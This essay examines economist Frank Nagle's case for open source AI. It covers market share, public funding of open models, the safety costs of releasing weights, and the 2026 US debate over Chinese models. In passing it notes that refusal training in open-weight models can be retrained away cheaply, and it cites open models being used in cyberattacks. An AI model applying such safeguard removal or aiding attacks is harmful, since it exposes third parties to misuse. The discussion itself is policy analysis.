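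Some of the other findings aren't about openness. Nagle reports that 95 percent of surveyed hiring managers don't plan to cut staff because of AI, and that AI skills may raise wages by more than 20 percent. Both findings would apply equally to closed models. His own study of AI and programmers was about GitHub's Copilot, a proprietary product.

The report leaves several questions to future research, including whether open source AI leads to more start-ups, patents or efficient research, and how the costs of open and proprietary systems compare across industries. Nagle and Yue acknowledged later that year that nobody had yet measured the spillovers their savings estimate leaves out. Nagle believes these spillovers are large, but without measurements this is a reasonable inference from software that he has not established.

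### A split market?

In TFiR's *How CTOs Should Evaluate Open vs Closed AI Models*, Nagle predicted that open and closed models would divide the market within five years, as operating systems did. Linux gradually replaced proprietary systems on servers, where cost and customisation mattered most, while Windows kept the desktop, where people wanted ease of use and support. He expects open models to take over infrastructure and routine uses, and closed ones to keep specialised fields such as healthcare, where buyers want someone to be accountable. He also thinks governments' wish not to depend on foreign suppliers will help open models.

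The forecast is sensible but hard to prove wrong, since almost any mixture of open and closed models would fit it. The choice of healthcare is also weaker than it sounds, because a few months earlier Nagle had named it as a field where open models already matched proprietary ones and institutions were gaining the confidence to adopt them.

Open models went from about a fifth of tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025 to 69 percent in the week of 2026 that Tunguz examined, but their share of large companies' spending appears to have fallen. In July 2026, the IWB Blog quoted Jesse Zhang, chief executive of the customer service company Decagon, as saying that open models had fallen from 19 to 11 percent of enterprise spending on language models in a year. The blog gives no source for this. The 11 percent matches Menlo Ventures' estimate for the end of 2025, so it is probably the same number and is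 weak evidence about 2026.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because one measures tokens and the other measures dollars. At the average prices Nagle and Yue found in 2025, closed models would still receive about 78 percent of spending in a market where open models handled 69 percent of the tokens.

Zhang has an explanation that partly supports Nagle. Companies with a new use for AI don't yet know what the task requires, so they pay for the most capable closed model. Once they understand the task, they can retrain a small open model to do it quickly. Decagon runs about 90 percent of its workloads on open models, and Zhang says it chose them for speed and control rather than cost, because closed developers don't sell small models that customers can reshape. If he is right, the choice between open and closed models will depend on how mature the use is rather than on the industry,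 and open models' share of spending should rise as more uses mature. But this is the experience of one company in a field with unusually repetitive work, and closed developers could respond with cheaper small models and better customisation tools.

By October 2026, closed models were reportedly again offering the best performance for the price. If that lasts, cost will no longer be a reason to choose open models for routine work, and Nagle's forecast will depend on buyers who want control.

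In June, the US Commerce Department issued an export control order against two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. A company that already had an open model on its own machines could have kept using it. R Street, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of open-weight alternatives.

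## Should governments fund open models, given the safety risks?

Nagle has argued since the COVID-19 pandemic that the US government should help pay for open source software. He starts from the usual problem with public goods, which is that a programmer who publishes a useful library can't charge the firms that benefit from it. She has little reason to spend another month improving it, even if that would save those firms millions, but public money can pay for her time. Nagle has extended this argument to AI only in passing. Models differ from libraries in two ways that matter here. They take a lot of expensive computing power to train and run, and people can use them to harm strangers.

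### Nagle's proposals for software

In Brookings' *Why Congress should invest in open-source software*, written during the pandemic, Nagle asked Congress to put three things in its next infrastructure bill: direct funding, procurement rules that favour free software, and tax credits for volunteers. In 2021 he endorsed a federal centre for open source infrastructure and security, which Ramaswami (2021), in *Securing Open Source Software at the Source*, had proposed. His fullest plan came a year later. Nagle (2022), in *Strengthening digital infrastructure*, made 11 proposals in four groups:

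- A federal open source office, probably inside the White House, to coordinate the rest.
- Better statistics on who writes free software, who uses it, and what policies governments and companies have towards it.
- Research grants, training, tax credits for individuals and companies, and clearer rules on licences, patents and antitrust.
- Money for security audits and repairs, partnerships with industry, and a duty on software sellers to list the components in their products.

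He didn't estimate what the package would cost. To show that such spending pays off, he cited a return of at least 17 percent on the federal supercomputing money that led to the Apache web server, compared with the government's usual baseline of 7 percent. He also cited GPS, which the government provides for free and which has brought American companies $1.4 trillion in gains. Both are successes picked in hindsight, and a government that funds software will also pay for projects that fail.

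His French evidence is more useful because it comes from evaluating a policy. After France passed a law favouring free software in government purchasing, the number of new IT start-ups rose by as much as 18 percent and IT employment by as much as 14 percent. But this evidence supports purchasing rules, which Nagle considers less important than direct investment.

None of the 11 proposals concerns AI models. Nagle came closest to proposing funding for them in brief remarks in his interview with Eastwood for MIT Sloan. He said that the United States is putting money into data centres but not into models, and that paying for its own frontier models might help it keep up with China. He reasoned that countries without much money will turn to open models, and that if those all come from China, American influence may wane, as it did in Africa and Asia when China paid for infrastructure there. He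 didn't say how much to spend, whether the government or companies should pay, or which models to release. He doesn't appear to have developed the idea in an op-ed or testimony.

The remark also differs from the argument about the programmer and her library. That argument was about underinvestment, which is a reason to fund useful work wherever it happens. Competition with China is a reason to fund American work even if a Chinese substitute is free.

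### Does the argument carry over to models?

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, pointed out that training carries hardware and energy costs on a scale that traditional open source projects never faced. Volunteers can't cover those costs by donating their time. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, added that if open models have learned from the outputs of closed ones, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". In that case, moving buyers from closed to open models would shrink the revenue that pays for some of the open models' progress, which makes the need for another source of funding look greater.

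Running a model is expensive too. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call advanced models "impure public goods" because nobody can use them without private inputs such as computing power and energy. They compare a model to a library where the books are free but there are so many that most readers have to hire a guide. GPS, Nagle's example, is much closer to a pure public good, since another driver using the signal adds nothing to the cost of the satellites.

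Tan and colleagues still want governments to fund open models, including hosting, adapting and maintaining them as well as the initial training. They admit that companies such as Meta would gain from publicly funded hosting, since cheaper computing makes the products built on top more valuable. A government could also pay for an excellent open model that hardly anybody uses. Tan and colleagues report that in May 2025 users downloaded one of Meta's small Llama models about 6 million times a month and a comparable model from the nonprofit OLMo project 29,000 times.

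A subsidy also achieves little if companies would have released their models anyway. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) studied why companies release models openly. In their economic model, a company chooses how open to make an AI model, and outside developers then choose which one to build on. More openness can bring more users now, and what those users build helps the company improve its next version. Using data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they estimated that the immediate benefits cover less than half of what openness costs the company, and that expected later gains account for most of the incentive.

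The "less than half" figure is fragile. Nobody observes the cost of openness directly, so Jamison and Yu inferred it from the degree of openness companies chose, assuming that each extra user brings in 2.5 units of revenue. In the next step, they put that revenue at 0.03 units. They tried repeating the two steps until the numbers agreed, but the procedure was unstable. They call the result preliminary.

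Even if the figure is right, a short-term loss doesn't show that a company needs a subsidy. A drug company, for example, loses money on research for years before it sells anything. Governments would only need to pay for releases that benefit the public a lot but the company too little, even in the long run.

Another of their estimates suggests where those releases might be. They scored each model's quality from 0 to 1 and found that

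effect of openness on adoption = 6.453 − 14.923 × quality

For a model of median quality (0.169), the effect of openness is about +3.9, so openness attracts users. The effect falls to zero at a quality of about 0.43 and is about −2.1 for the best model in the data (0.575). Jamison and Yu suggest that the strongest models need so much hardware that most developers can't run them locally, which removes much of the advantage of having the weights. If so, companies have the least commercial reason to open their best models. A subsidy would make the most difference for these models, but their release also worries safety researchers most.

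Chinese companies already release strong models without American help, and US firms that want cheap AI can download them, which further weakens the purely economic case for a subsidy. The remaining reason for one is insurance against losing that supply. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, found that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models. The committees see a deliberate plan to create dependence. Shao and Graylin (2026) disagree in *Has the AI race shifted*. They think Chinese companies turned to openness because US export controls left them short of chips, and that the companies earn money by selling hosted versions of their models.

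The insurance argument works under either account, because a company can stop releasing models for commercial reasons as easily as for political ones. But downloaded weights keep working after releases stop, so the United States would lose only future versions. Private investment may also provide some of the insurance. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the chip maker Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October 2026. Nvidia gains when more people run models on its chips, so it has a reason to pay for models that others use for free.

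### What Nagle has said about safety

Nagle has written a lot about software security but very little about the dangers of AI. In their 2025 paper, Nagle and Yue list safety, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and security among the possible reasons buyers prefer closed models. They do not assign a cost to harm to third parties, such as a hospital that a criminal attacks using a model somebody else released. Eastwood likewise reports that companies may have security or regulatory concerns that are easier to resolve with closed models, but these are also the customer's own concerns.

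His security research deals with accidental flaws in software rather than deliberate misuse. In Brookings' *How to prioritize the improvement of open-source software security*, Nagle discussed Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that attackers tried to exploit more than 800,000 times in 72 hours. Many firms didn't know that their products contained the tool. Nagle proposed finding out which packages are most widely used, checking those first and supporting their maintenance. That works because every user has a reason to install the new version once the maintainers have corrected a flaw. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a bank has no reason to install a safer version, because the model is already doing what they want.

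Developers of closed models can respond to misuse by changing the model or blocking the customer. Developers of open-weight models lose both options on release because they can't recall the copies. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but people with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee put the computing cost of retraining one leading Chinese model this way at a few thousand dollars.

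Economists would call the resulting harm a negative spillover. The theory behind Nagle's funding argument is that developers release too little when they can't charge for the benefits to others, and it equally implies that they release too much when they don't pay for the harms. Nagle has made the first point about software but hasn't addressed the second for AI. Whether the government should subsidise a release, leave it alone or discourage it depends on which spillover is larger.

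### How much risk does a release add?

Supporters of open models reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, since criminals can already misuse closed models, steal them or use older tools. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* applies this argument to an American ban, saying that it would do little to reduce the danger and that open models also help defenders. An attacker abroad who already has a Chinese model's weights could still use them after Washington barred American firms from doing so.

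The reply is strong when the new model is no better than what people can already download. It weakens as open models approach the best closed ones, because an attacker's alternative is then a monitored service that may cut him off. Events in 2026 showed how quickly a judgement about marginal risk can go out of date. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September, an American AI developer reported that the newest open model from another Chinese company, Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. American developers have a commercial interest in such findings,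 but the US standards agency NIST also identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far.

The House Homeland Security Committee also points to South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks in September and October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that people misuse open models, but it's unclear how much the model helped, since the attacker might have succeeded with something else.

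Marginal risk creates a problem for Nagle's idea of competing with China. A subsidised American model weaker than the Chinese ones would add little danger but win few users abroad. A model that beats them would be more useful, but its new capabilities could not be withdrawn once released. Comparing each release only with the one before can also hide a large total increase in risk from many small steps.

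### A break-even calculation

The following calculation is an illustration and isn't Nagle's. Suppose open models bring benefits worth *B* a year and raise the yearly chance of a disaster costing *D* by *p*. The benefits equal the expected extra damage when *p* = *B* / *D*. If openness yields $25 billion a year and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the break-even increase is 2.5 percentage points a year, or one extra disaster every 40 years on average.

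Much of that $25 billion isn't a gain to society, because sellers would lose what buyers save. If only $2.5 billion is a social gain, the break-even point falls to 0.25 percent, or one disaster every 400 years. The $25 billion is also what buyers could have saved by switching, and most didn't switch. Nagle and Yue estimated that open models were already saving their users at most $1.23 billion a year, which would put the break-even point at about 0.12 percent.

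Wider benefits could raise the acceptable risk again. If the new products and research that open models make possible were worth $100 billion a year, society could accept an added risk of 10 percent on this reasoning. Most people would probably reject that risk, since a disaster on this scale does more damage than its average yearly cost suggests. Nobody has good estimates of the wider benefits or the added risk, and the answer depends far more on both than on the exact size of the savings.

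For a funding decision, *B* and *p* should cover only what the funded model adds. Suppose a subsidised model gives society $500 million a year beyond what existing open models provide. Before counting the cost of the subsidy, the model would be worth releasing only if it raised the yearly risk of the $1 trillion disaster by less than 0.05 percentage points.

### The American debate in 2026

US officials spent much of 2026 arguing about whether to restrict Chinese open models. In 2025, officials had already considered blacklisting several Chinese labs and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Colleagues who feared the plans would slow innovation blocked them. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government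 panel approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June 2026, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

Moonshot revived the question on 16 July by releasing Kimi K3, which scored near the top on benchmarks and cost much less than its rivals. The White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of copying Anthropic's closed model Fable through large-scale distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against the restrictions.

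On 24 July a large group of companies and nonprofits published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories, who included OpenAI but not Anthropic, conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

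The administration backed away from a ban and tried instead to make American models more competitive. By mid-October it had not blacklisted anyone over distillation, according to Zhou, though Zhipu was already on the list. Members of Congress had proposed keeping Chinese models out of federal agencies, and a Senate defence bill would have barred the Pentagon from using models derived from them. Neither measure was law at that point. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee's first recommendation was "Build the American Alternative".

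Nagle doesn't appear to have joined this debate publicly. The July letter lists only organisations, including the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, which have each made him a chief economist. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* does cite his $24.8 billion estimate as potential savings for consumers and businesses.

### Funding openness without releasing every model

A government can support open AI without paying for the release of the most capable weights. Most of what Nagle proposed for software could be applied to AI within that limit, including research grants, training, better usage statistics and security audits. The House committees worry that companies can rename and adapt a downloaded model until their customers no longer know what they are using, and Nagle's idea of a component list would help with that. Providing the shared datasets and testing tools requested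 in the July letter wouldn't require anyone to release a dangerous model either.

Public hosting is another option. Tan and colleagues cite the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that lets researchers examine the internals of open-weight models without owning the hardware. A government could offer similar access to a powerful model while keeping its weights private. Researchers would get much of the benefit of inspection, and the operator could still withdraw the model if something went wrong. But companies wouldn't get a copy they fully control, which is one of the main attractions of open weights.

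If a model might eventually be safe to publish, it is worth waiting for test results before releasing its weights, provided the delay does users little harm. Developers can still release the weights later, but they can't withdraw them once they are public. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security, proposes making market access for all models depend on tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A public funder could impose the same condition through its grants, without a new law.

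US policy has so far gone the other way. In August 2026, the White House introduced voluntary testing before release but left out American open-weight models for now, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relayed American press reports. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because developers of closed models can still fix problems afterward.
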